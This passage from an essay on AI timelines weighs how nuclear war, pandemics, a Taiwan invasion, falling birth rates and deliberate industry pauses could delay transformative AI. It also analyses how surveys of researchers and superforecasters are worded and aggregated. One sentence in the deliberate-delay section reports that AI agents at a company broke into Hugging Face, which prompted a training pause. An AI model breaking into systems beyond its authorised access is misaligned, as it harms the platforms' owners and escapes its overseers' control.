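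Whether a nuclear war would stop AI research also depends on where it is fought. The experts Williams and colleagues surveyed spread the risk fairly evenly over five conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. A war between India and Pakistan could kill tens of millions of people and leave almost all of the world's AI laboratories and chip factories standing. The hazard of a nuclear war that stops AI research is therefore lower than the hazard of a nuclear catastrophe, perhaps by half.

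Survey answers about rare disasters also depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind several of these surveys. Members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. The median fell to 1 in 15 million when the institute first showed examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X". titotal concludes that such estimates are more likely to confuse than inform. That seems too harsh for nuclear war, where experts can reason about real arsenals and past crises, but the experiment is a good reason to distrust small differences between surveys.

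### Why survival so far proves little

No nuclear war has killed 10 million people in the 81 years since Hiroshima. The chance of such a record is 96% if the hazard is 0.05% a year, and 67% if it is 0.5%. A forecaster who started out evenly divided between the two rates should now be only 59% confident in the lower one. The record is stronger evidence against the highest estimates. If the hazard of any nuclear use in war had been 3% a year since 1945, the chance of avoiding it would have been only 9%.

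A clean record may be weaker evidence of a low extinction risk than it seems. Suppose a forecaster is considering a war that would kill everyone, and finds hazards of 0.1% and 2% a year equally plausible. The chance of surviving 81 years is 92% at the lower rate and 20% at the higher, so the usual calculation makes the lower rate 82% likely. But survivors would see a clean record at either rate, because nobody would be left to observe an extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this gap in the evidence the "anthropic shadow". On their view, the forecaster can't use the clean record as ordinary evidence that the hazard is low.

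Some philosophers, including Teruji Thomas, reject the argument because they think the fact that a person is alive itself needs explaining, and is more likely if the hazard is low. The dispute is unresolved, but it affects only part of the problem for AI forecasts. A war that killed a third of humanity would leave billions of survivors, so its absence from history is fairly good evidence that such wars are rare. The argument is strongest for extinction and for collapses that leave few people to keep records. These are also the most likely causes of a halt.

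The record without collapse also includes only a short period of exposure to modern dangers. Nuclear arsenals large enough to destroy several countries have existed for about seventy years, and people have been able to engineer pathogens for less time than that. Earlier centuries therefore provide no evidence about the risk from either.

### Pandemics and Taiwan

Four pandemics have each killed more than a million people in the past hundred years: the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV and Covid-19. That suggests a chance of about 4% a year, or one in three per decade. Marani and colleagues (2021) used records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate that a pandemic as severe as Covid-19 has roughly a 2% chance of occurring each year.

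Much worse pandemics seem far less likely. Hadshar reports that superforecasters from the 2022 tournament that produced the lower nuclear figures gave a 1% chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 0.8% for an engineered one. Together that is about 0.02% a year, less than a hundredth of the rate for million-death pandemics. The organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey afterwards because funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The estimate for engineered pathogens is the most likely to be out of date, since more capable AI could make such pathogens easier to design.

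The hazard from conflict over Taiwan is larger, and the evidence is thinner. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030, or about 5% a year. More recent reporting suggests that the hazard is lower now and perhaps higher later, so a constant yearly rate is a poor fit. According to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), American officials think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely, because anti-corruption campaigns have weakened China's military readiness and Beijing is waiting for Taiwan's 2028 election. They think China may consider force afterwards if the pro-independence party wins again.

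A forecaster also can't simply add the Taiwan hazard to the nuclear one. The same experts thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. If the overall risk is 5% and the chance of an invasion is 25%, the risk is 10% with an invasion and 3.3% without one. Half of the total nuclear risk then comes from futures where China has invaded Taiwan, so a model that treats the two hazards as independent counts many of the same futures twice.

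### What past wars, pandemics and shortages did

The world wars both slowed technology and sped it up, and which effect was larger depended on the place and the field. The BBC shut down its television service in September 1939 and reopened it in June 1946, so television reached the public years late. But governments spent heavily on radar in the same years, and because radar uses much of the same electronics, the technology behind television advanced faster than it would have in peacetime. The American army also paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers.

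Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, found that places that received more of the American government's wartime research contracts patented more for decades afterwards and developed more high-technology employment. The First World War had the opposite effect on basic science. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists who depended on recent work from abroad with those who depended on work from their own countries. After 1914, when the war and a later boycott cut international contact, the first group published less in leading journals and produced less Nobel-nominated research.

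Damage seems to last longer when a country loses people than when it loses buildings. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared science departments in Germany and Austria that lost staff when the Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists with others that lost buildings to Allied bombs. In the short run, losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing a tenth of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered, but those that lost scientists were still behind decades later.

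A war could speed up AI development or delay it. AI has obvious military uses, so a government at war would probably prioritise it, as happened with radar, rather than set it aside, as happened with television. But American laboratories in the 1940s were out of range of enemy bombers. A nuclear war between the United States and China would strike the two countries that lead the field, killing researchers and wrecking data centres. We can't estimate from past wars how long recovery would take.

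Pandemics have had little effect on invention. Berkes and colleagues compared American cities during the influenza pandemic of 1918. Those that kept schools and public places closed for longer patented no less during the pandemic, and more afterwards. In April 2020, scientists in America and Europe told Myers and colleagues that they were working 54 hours a week, down from 61 before Covid. If that 11% drop had lasted a whole year, they would have lost about six weeks of work. AI progressed quickly throughout the pandemic. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would disrupt invention more. The closest precedent is the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people. The population took more than a century to recover, although Gutenberg was printing books within about a hundred years.

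The chip shortage that began during Covid forced carmakers to cut production by millions of vehicles, but AI laboratories kept training larger models because they could outbid other customers for the limited supply. Losing Taiwan's factories would be far worse, because there would be few chips to bid for. The best guide to the length of the delay is how long it takes to build replacement factories. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there at the end of 2024, about four and a half years later. TSMC had engineers and suppliers in Taiwan to help, which a company rebuilding after an invasion might not have.

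A four-year gap in the chip supply could delay AI by more or less than four years. Existing chips would keep running and researchers would still improve algorithms. But if the world's AI computing power would otherwise have kept doubling every nine months, as it has recently, four years without new chips would leave laboratories with about a fortieth of what they expected. Factories outside Taiwan would reduce this shortfall, and more of them open every year. A delay of two to six years seems a reasonable guess for a milestone that needs much more computing power than exists today, and almost no delay for one that doesn't.

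### Recovery after a collapse

Even the economic effects of a large nuclear war are uncertain. Users answering Metaculus' *If >100 offensive nuclear detonations occur by 2050* gave a 95% chance that world trade in goods would fall by at least a tenth for a year or more. But a severe recession could cause a fall that large, so the forecast hardly narrows down whether research would resume in five years or five hundred.

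Both cities attacked with nuclear weapons recovered quickly. Davis and Weinstein (2002) found that Nagasaki had returned to its pre-war growth path by about 1960 and Hiroshima by about 1975. They could draw builders and materials from the rest of Japan, which could trade with the United States. If a war destroyed most large cities at once, survivors would have no such help.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, guessed that civilisation would have a 95% chance of recovering its technology after a collapse if it still had easily mined coal, and 90% if it didn't. Lewis Dartnell, who has written a guide to rebuilding civilisation, thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at the least. Luisa Rodriguez published one of the few estimates of the odds of regaining industry from a pre-agricultural state. It covers recovery only up to the technology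 of early nineteenth-century England, and Rodriguez now considers its conclusion too optimistic.

These estimates concern whether civilisation recovers, but the arrival date also depends on how long recovery takes. People originally took about ten thousand years to get from farming to steam engines. Survivors of a collapse would have books, ruins to copy and the knowledge that machines are possible, so recovery seems more likely to take centuries than millennia. But they would have poorer ores, because earlier people mined the most accessible ones, and they might suffer another collapse before recovering. Repeated collapses could halt progress permanently, even if recovery from each one were likely.

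If the median arrival date for transformative AI is twenty years away, it stays the same whether recovery from a global collapse takes three centuries or never happens. But the chance that transformative AI never arrives depends on whether civilization recovers. If the chance of a collapse this century is 2% and the chance of recovery is 90%, the chance that it never arrives is 0.2%.

### Hanson's innovation pause

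The economist Robin Hanson argues that innovation could stop for generations without any disaster. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most of the world. Once the population starts to shrink, the economy will shrink too, with fewer inventors and fewer customers for inventions. Hanson expects innovation to nearly stop, and to resume only after groups that still have large families, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, have grown into a large part of humanity.

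Even a slow population decline could greatly delay a research milestone or prevent it. An average of 1.5 children per woman, against a replacement level of about 2.1, shrinks each generation by more than a quarter, or about 1% a year. If the number of researchers falls at the same rate, all research after the peak adds up to 100 years of work at the peak level. A milestone that needs 50 more years of such work arrives after 69 years. One that needs 90 years of work takes 230, and one that needs more than 100 never arrives unless the population recovers. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Charles Jones, 2022) reaches a similar result with a formal model in which the stock of ideas levels off as the population falls.

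At their current growth rate, the Amish would take nearly three centuries to reach eight billion people. There are about 400,000 of them, and their numbers double roughly every twenty years. A projection that long is not very reliable, because groups that grow so large tend to change, and high birth rates have fallen almost everywhere else.

The number of researchers doesn't have to fall with the population. Only about one person in a thousand works full-time in research, and raising that to two would offset 70 years of population decline at 1% a year. Many talented people in poor countries still have no chance of a scientific career. More importantly, AI systems can do some of the research, and computing power doesn't shrink when birth rates fall. Hanson accepts that AI able to replace human workers would prevent the pause, but he has long expected such AI to arrive much later than most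 AI researchers do.

Timing is the strongest reason to give Hanson's argument little weight in most forecasts. The United Nations expects the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s. If a forecaster gives transformative AI a 90% chance of arriving by then, the pause can affect only the remaining 10%. The argument is important for that 10%, though, because if AI turns out to be very hard to build, the pause could extend the delay from decades to centuries.

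### Deliberate delay

Companies have begun to delay AI on purpose. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

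On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

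A day later, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the postponement.

Six weeks is the delay to one training run at one company, while the two or three days are the change in when AI reaches a dangerous level. The second figure is smaller because Anthropic did not stop the rest of its research. Its staff can go on testing algorithms and improving existing models using the AI systems they already have, and the delayed run can use what they learn. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would make research 7% faster than the old one. Anthropic would then lose about three days of research by going without it for 42 days.

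Competitors also keep working. According to a proposal for a joint pause, summarised by Fudan University, any laboratory that stops alone falls behind without achieving its aims. So a six-week interruption can be a real sacrifice for Anthropic, as Amodei says, and still barely change when transformative AI arrives.

The AI Futures Project expects larger delays from rules that affect research directly, such as a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

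| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computation for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |
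| International slowdown under the project's own plan | Superintelligence | Until 2040 |

A waiting period can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies to every generation of models. Researchers always work with slightly older AI assistants, so each new model arrives a little later and the delays add up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They point out that this is well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for, because research continues with the best model already in use.

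The estimate for the cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In its example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make its models more capable. The proposal would have it cut this to 15% from January 2027, use the rest for customers and safety work, and let auditors check its records. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in the details. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap, which slows research at once, with a waiting period, whose benefits come later.

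All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. The project also campaigns for a longer slowdown, which gives it a reason to find Anthropic's steps inadequate. The explanation for the small effect is still convincing, because it depends only on most research having continued.

A single country may not be able to sustain a delay of many years. Lifland argues that the American lead over China is far too short to allow such a slowdown without an international agreement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about what the United States can do alone, because the country has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and could use that advantage to catch up later. That makes a national slowdown of a year or so seem feasible, but it is harder to see how the advantage would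 sustain one until 2040.

Six authors at the AI Futures Project aim for that date in a plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) described in July. Kokotajlo, one of the six, gives 2030 as his median for AI that matches the best human specialists, so by his estimate the plan would mean a delay of about ten years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement with no fixed end, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development can continue safely. Both are recommendations, and neither includes an estimate of how likely governments are to adopt it.

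There are few precedents for such interruptions. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without a binding treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, less than three years later. Biologists who halted some genetic-engineering experiments in 1974 had rules for restarting them by 1976. Verification might make an AI agreement last longer, but these examples suggest that a halt is more likely to last years than decades. One of the few published numbers is a guess used in the ten-factor model, that regulation had a 30% chance of derailing progress by 2043, equivalent to 1.8% a year.

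### Hazard and delay compared

The dangers whose hazard rates are best known tend to delay AI least. The surveys support a combined hazard rate of roughly 0.05% to 0.3% a year for disasters that could stop work for decades, somewhat below the 0.5% used in the earlier examples. A forecaster who uses a higher figure has to justify it by the chance of an international halt or by dangers the surveys missed.

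| Interruption | Yearly hazard | Likely delay to AI | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of nuclear weapons in war | 1–3% | None to a few years | Poor: two forecasts on one website conflict |
| Nuclear war with at least 10 million deaths | 0.05–0.5% | Years to centuries, depending on where it happens | Fair for the hazard, very poor for the delay |
| Pandemic on the scale of Covid | 2–4% | Weeks to months | Good: several cases in the past century |
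| Pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity | About 0.02% | Perhaps decades | Poor: one survey from 2022 |
| Invasion of Taiwan | About 5% in a 2024 survey, now probably lower until 2028 | 2–6 years if AI needs many more chips | Fair for the hazard, poor for the delay |
| Falling population | Gradual, mostly after the 2080s | Generations, if AI has not arrived by then | Theory, with no modern precedent |
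| Delay by one company | Already happening | Days to weeks | Fair: one model, but a clear mechanism |
| Cap on research computation | No good estimate | About a year | Poor: one rough calculation |
| International halt | No good estimate; one guess of 1.8% for regulation | Years, perhaps a decade or more | Very poor: proposals and loose historical parallels |

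## Surveys of researchers and how their tails are handled

The best-known surveys of AI researchers deliberately exclude wars, plagues and other interruptions from their main question. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run them four times since 2016, questioning researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Before giving dates for "high-level machine intelligence", respondents are told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their 2023 answer, a 50% chance by 2047, is therefore an undisrupted forecast.

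The instruction leaves some cases open. A nuclear war is clearly a major negative disruption, but a respondent who approves of a treaty against large training runs may not count it as one. Losing Taiwan's chip factories is also an unclear case, because it would hurt AI far more than science in general. Respondents also read "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a law that stopped companies from using such machines shouldn't change the date. For narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, AI Impacts asked respondents to count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to, and to ignore whether it would. That removes part of what Chalmers called motivational defeaters. It is hard to know how respondents treated a ban on research when they answered the main question.

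### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The same instruction appears in an older survey, published in 2014 as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at a meeting on AGI in Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Each respondent gave the years by which the chance of this would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, or ticked a box marked "never".

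| Chance that the machine exists | Median answer | Mean answer | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 people (1%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 (4%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 (16%) |

The gap between the median and the mean grows from 14 years in the first row to 108 in the last, because a few people gave very late dates. The means also have to leave out everyone who ticked "never", whereas a median can include them.

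The 28 people in the last row thought there was more than a 10% chance that the machine would never exist, even with science undisturbed. If they followed the instruction to assume undisturbed science, they must have thought that the problem might be insoluble or that people might decide not to solve it, not that nuclear war might intervene. Few other surveys isolate that part of the right tail so clearly.

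In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the survey's medians put too little probability on late dates. A 10% chance of no such machine by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low to him, and he pointed to AI researchers' poor record of predicting their own field. The survey's forecast assumed no disruption, so his all-in forecast, with catastrophe included, would have needed an even heavier tail. Fast progress in the twelve years since has made the 10% easier to defend.

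### Two questions with seventy years between them

AI Impacts asks about human-level performance in two ways. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the forecast dates for the two have never been close, although they ought to be, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

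| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Only the question about tasks includes the instruction to assume no disruption. The occupations date is therefore closer to a forecast that accounts for possible disruption, and the 69-year gap between the two dates in 2023 could be read as the researchers' allowance for catastrophe.

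The estimated risk of catastrophe is too low to explain why the 2023 forecast for occupations has a median as late as 2116. The forecast for tasks reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Pushing its median back to 2116 would take a halt hazard of about 2% a year, whereas the surveys of nuclear and pandemic risk support 0.05% to 0.3%. Even at 0.3%, the median moves by only a year or two, though the chance of arrival by 2110 falls from 80% to about 74%. The occupations forecast also reaches 10% in 2037, ten years after the tasks forecast, and little catastrophe risk accumulates by then.

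The order of the questions is a more likely cause. People in the occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date for the automation of all jobs. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap.

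Another change of wording has a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The other half gave the chance of arrival within 10, 20 or 40 years (50 instead of 40 for occupations). For all tasks, the first form led to a 50% chance after 17 years and the second to a 50% chance after 34. The published dates combine the two. This difference should concern forecasters much more than a year or two of adjustment for nuclear war.

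Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later, which is hard to explain by anything that happened in AI.

The sample seems less of a problem. In 2023 AI Impacts sent about 20,000 authors a deliberately vague invitation and offered to pay them, and 15% took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a representative sample would probably give slightly earlier dates. Grace, who wrote the FAQ, still wants readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

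AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The questions hardly change between surveys, so that the answers stay comparable. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a web page on AI scenarios, notes that the chance the median researcher gives to an outcome as bad as human extinction doubled between the third survey and the fourth, to 10%. This increase doesn't imply a longer wait for advanced AI, because the question is about what advanced AI might do once it exists.

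### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent in these surveys gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much those two steps affect the result.

The obvious shortcut is to average the years people gave, and it fails completely. These are the raw answers on full automation of labour from respondents who named a number of years:

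| Chance of full automation | Mean answer | Median answer | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 508,000 years | 40 years | 100 years |
| 50% | 784,000 years | 70 years | 200 years |
| 90% | 1,010,000 years | 100 years | 500 years |

About 390 people saw this version, so their answers to the 50% question add up to about 300 million years. A single answer of 300 million would be enough to produce that total. The wait can't be less than zero but has no upper limit, so a few enormous answers outweigh all the others.

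AI Impacts instead fits a gamma curve to each person's three points. The curve has only two parameters, so it can match two points exactly but generally not all three. AI Impacts therefore chooses the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability. Adamczewski noticed that when the three points don't suit a gamma curve, this method tends to match two of them and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point.

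One respondent gave a 90% chance of the milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fit reduced the chance of a later date or "never" from 10% to 0.02%, which multiplied the odds of arrival within 150 years by 777.

Squared error allows this because it treats a ten-point miss as equally bad anywhere on the scale. Changing a respondent's 90% to 99.98% adds about as much error as changing 50% to 60%, though the first change nearly eliminates their tail and the second hardly alters their view. Adamczewski recommends log loss, a penalty that grows very quickly when a curve gives almost no probability to something the respondent thought possible. By that measure, the first mistake is about 26 times as bad as the second. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points.

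Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast. The gamma curve fit most respondents acceptably but more than 15% of them extremely poorly, and Adamczewski admits that he doesn't fully understand why the poor fits have so little effect on the aggregate.

Better curve fitting also can't make up for questions that weren't asked. The survey asked respondents who received fixed years about full automation of labour only up to 2073. On average they gave it a 25% chance by then, so we don't know how they would distribute the other 75%. At least 15% of them gave a 0% chance even by 2073. Such a person might expect full automation in 2090 or in the year 5000, or might think it impossible, and no choice of curve can show which. A gamma curve also always rises to 100% eventually, so it turns any belief in "never" into a belief in a very late date.

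### Averaging people who disagree

Once each respondent has a curve, analysts can combine the curves at each year. AI Impacts takes the mean of the probabilities. Adamczewski prefers the median, partly because taking the median probability at each year gives the same result as taking the median year at each probability.

Suppose three researchers give a 100%, a 95% and a 5% chance of arrival by 2100. The mean is 67%, but the median is 95%, so using the median drops the sceptic's doubt from the forecast. At early dates, a few optimists pull the mean above the median. The median forecast therefore gives less probability than the mean to both very early and very late arrival.

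| What respondents dated | Curve | How combined | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for occupations comes from Adamczewski's rerun of the analysis, and the published figure is 2116.)

Hardly anyone seems to think full automation could take eight centuries, despite the 2843 in the second row. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted probabilities cluster near zero and near 100%. By 2500 most of the curves are close to 100%, but a minority are still much lower. The average can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of the curves stay near zero, however high the rest are. The date therefore depends on the most sceptical fifth or so of respondents, and for many of them the far end of the curve is only an extrapolation by the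 fitting software.

The median forecast reaches 80% in 2103, more than 700 years before the mean forecast does. But the median implies more confidence than the researchers have as a group, since a quarter of the individual curves give a 25% chance or less by 2103. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement and calls the mean a reasonable option. The mean seems better for studying the right tail, even though it produces absurd dates like 2843, because it keeps some of the sceptics' doubt. A reader who can't tell which experts are right should keep some of that doubt too. It is more sensible to quote the mean's probability at a date people might care about, such as 2100, than the date at which it reaches a high probability.

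The mean barely changes with how extreme an extreme view is. If one expert gives 10% and another 1%, the mean is 5.5%, and if the second expert changes to 0.1%, it only falls to 5.05%. An alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which falls from 3.2% to 1.0% in the same example. Adamczewski couldn't use it here because too many curves sit at exactly 0% or 100%, and one such curve can determine the result. When he capped the extreme values to get around this, he found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if nobody's probability could go below 10% or above 90%. A survey that combines its answers with the ordinary mean can't show much difference between researchers who leave a 5% chance of very late arrival and those who leave 0.5%.

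Adamczewski also merged the questions on tasks and occupations into one forecast, because readers were citing whichever they preferred. Among the first 20 academic works he found citing the survey, seven reported a date for one or both milestones. Six gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations. The date usually cited is therefore the earlier one, which came from the question with the no-disruption instruction. Merging corrects the selective quoting, but it also mixes a forecast that assumes no disruption with one that doesn't. This matters more for the 80% date than for the 2073 median.

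He suggests a headline of a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Two points on the curve are better than a median alone, because they at least show readers that there is a tail.

### Superforecasters and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute included questions about AI in its 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the results. The 169 participants worked in teams over four months, wrote out their reasons and had incentives for accuracy. In one question, they forecast when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an Atari game.

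| Group | Median date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (32–34 people) | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts (23–24) | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts only (9) | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

The question does not require participants to assume that science continues. Several teams considered interruptions. Their reasons for late dates included wars, economic downturns, deliberate slowdowns and a catastrophe from some other cause, and their reasons for early dates included an arms race set off by war. The forecasts therefore include the chance of such events, at least for the participants who took those reasons into account.

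Asking for dates is an awkward way to collect such forecasts, though. A 90% interval requires a date for the 95th percentile, and a forecaster who gives "never" a 10% chance can't provide one.

Another question in the tournament avoided this by fixing the dates and asking for the probability that Bostrom would have announced by each one that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%, 45.5% and 85%.

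That leaves the superforecasters with a 25% chance of no such announcement by 2100. The chances they gave of a nuclear war or a pandemic killing a tenth of humanity by then add up to less than 6%, and some of those disasters would strike after AGI had arrived. So catastrophes of this kind account for less than a quarter of that 25%. The rest must come from technical difficulty, deliberate restraint, smaller disruptions and doubts about whether Bostrom would make the announcement.

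These numbers are too inconsistent to rely on heavily. In a follow-up survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI, which the institute now defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that changes the world as much. They also gave a 3.8% chance that by 2070 the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year, but only 3% for the same event by 2100, even though a longer deadline can't make an event less likely. Hadshar also found that about 26% of superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years. These differences are larger than any plausible correction for war or disease.

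The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports on a survey from that April and May. It defines AGI as a system on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

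The panellists first gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The panellists then gave a date for this, assuming it happens. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The 2050 is therefore a conditional median, which leaves out the 20% of futures where the panel never agrees by 2100. Multiplying the two answers puts those futures back. (This is approximate, because the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median date.)

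| By the end of | Experts' chance if it happens before 2100 | Chance with the other 20% included |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is then about 2057, seven years later than the date a newspaper would quote. The best design in any of these surveys is still to ask separately how likely something is to happen and when it would happen if it does, because this shows how much probability is in the tail.

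The institute doesn't mention assuming that no catastrophe occurs when it describes the question, so the 20% should include catastrophes, along with AGI that arrives after 2100 or proves impossible. It also includes the chance that AGI exists but the panel can't agree that it does. That chance isn't negligible, because company heads and researchers already dispute whether AGI has arrived.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, had earlier treated predictions of what panellists would say as probabilities of the events themselves. The institute revised the report after critics including titotal pointed this out. Panellists answering the 2026 question do give a probability, but it is the probability of an agreement rather than of the event itself.

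Recent progress suggests that the early parts of these forecasts are too late. In the spring 2026 survey, experts expected the best AI system to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. While the survey was open, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Some forecasters have already moved their dates much earlier. For example, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down.

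Those misses are a good reason to move the middle of a survey's distribution earlier and to put less weight on technical difficulty in its tail. If the chance of a halt is 0.3% a year, moving the middle from 2050 to 2035 also lowers the chance that a halt comes before transformative AI by about four percentage points.

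## Forecasters' own distributions and what they leave out

A few forecasters publish a whole probability curve instead of three answers, so readers can see the shape of the tail. Toby Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought compares several of these curves, including Kokotajlo's, which peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030. Ord's own curve is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away.

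Kokotajlo and Ord forecast different milestones, which may explain part of the eight-year gap between their medians. An AI could match top experts in the laboratory, which is Kokotajlo's milestone, some time before it doubled the pace of science everywhere, as Ord's requires.

Ord also split Kokotajlo's curve by American presidential terms. The curve gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Even the most likely term has just over a third of the probability, so anyone who plans only for arrival in that term will probably have the timing wrong.

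### Revisions since March

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI is an Automated Coder once the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a forecast for this milestone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

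| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
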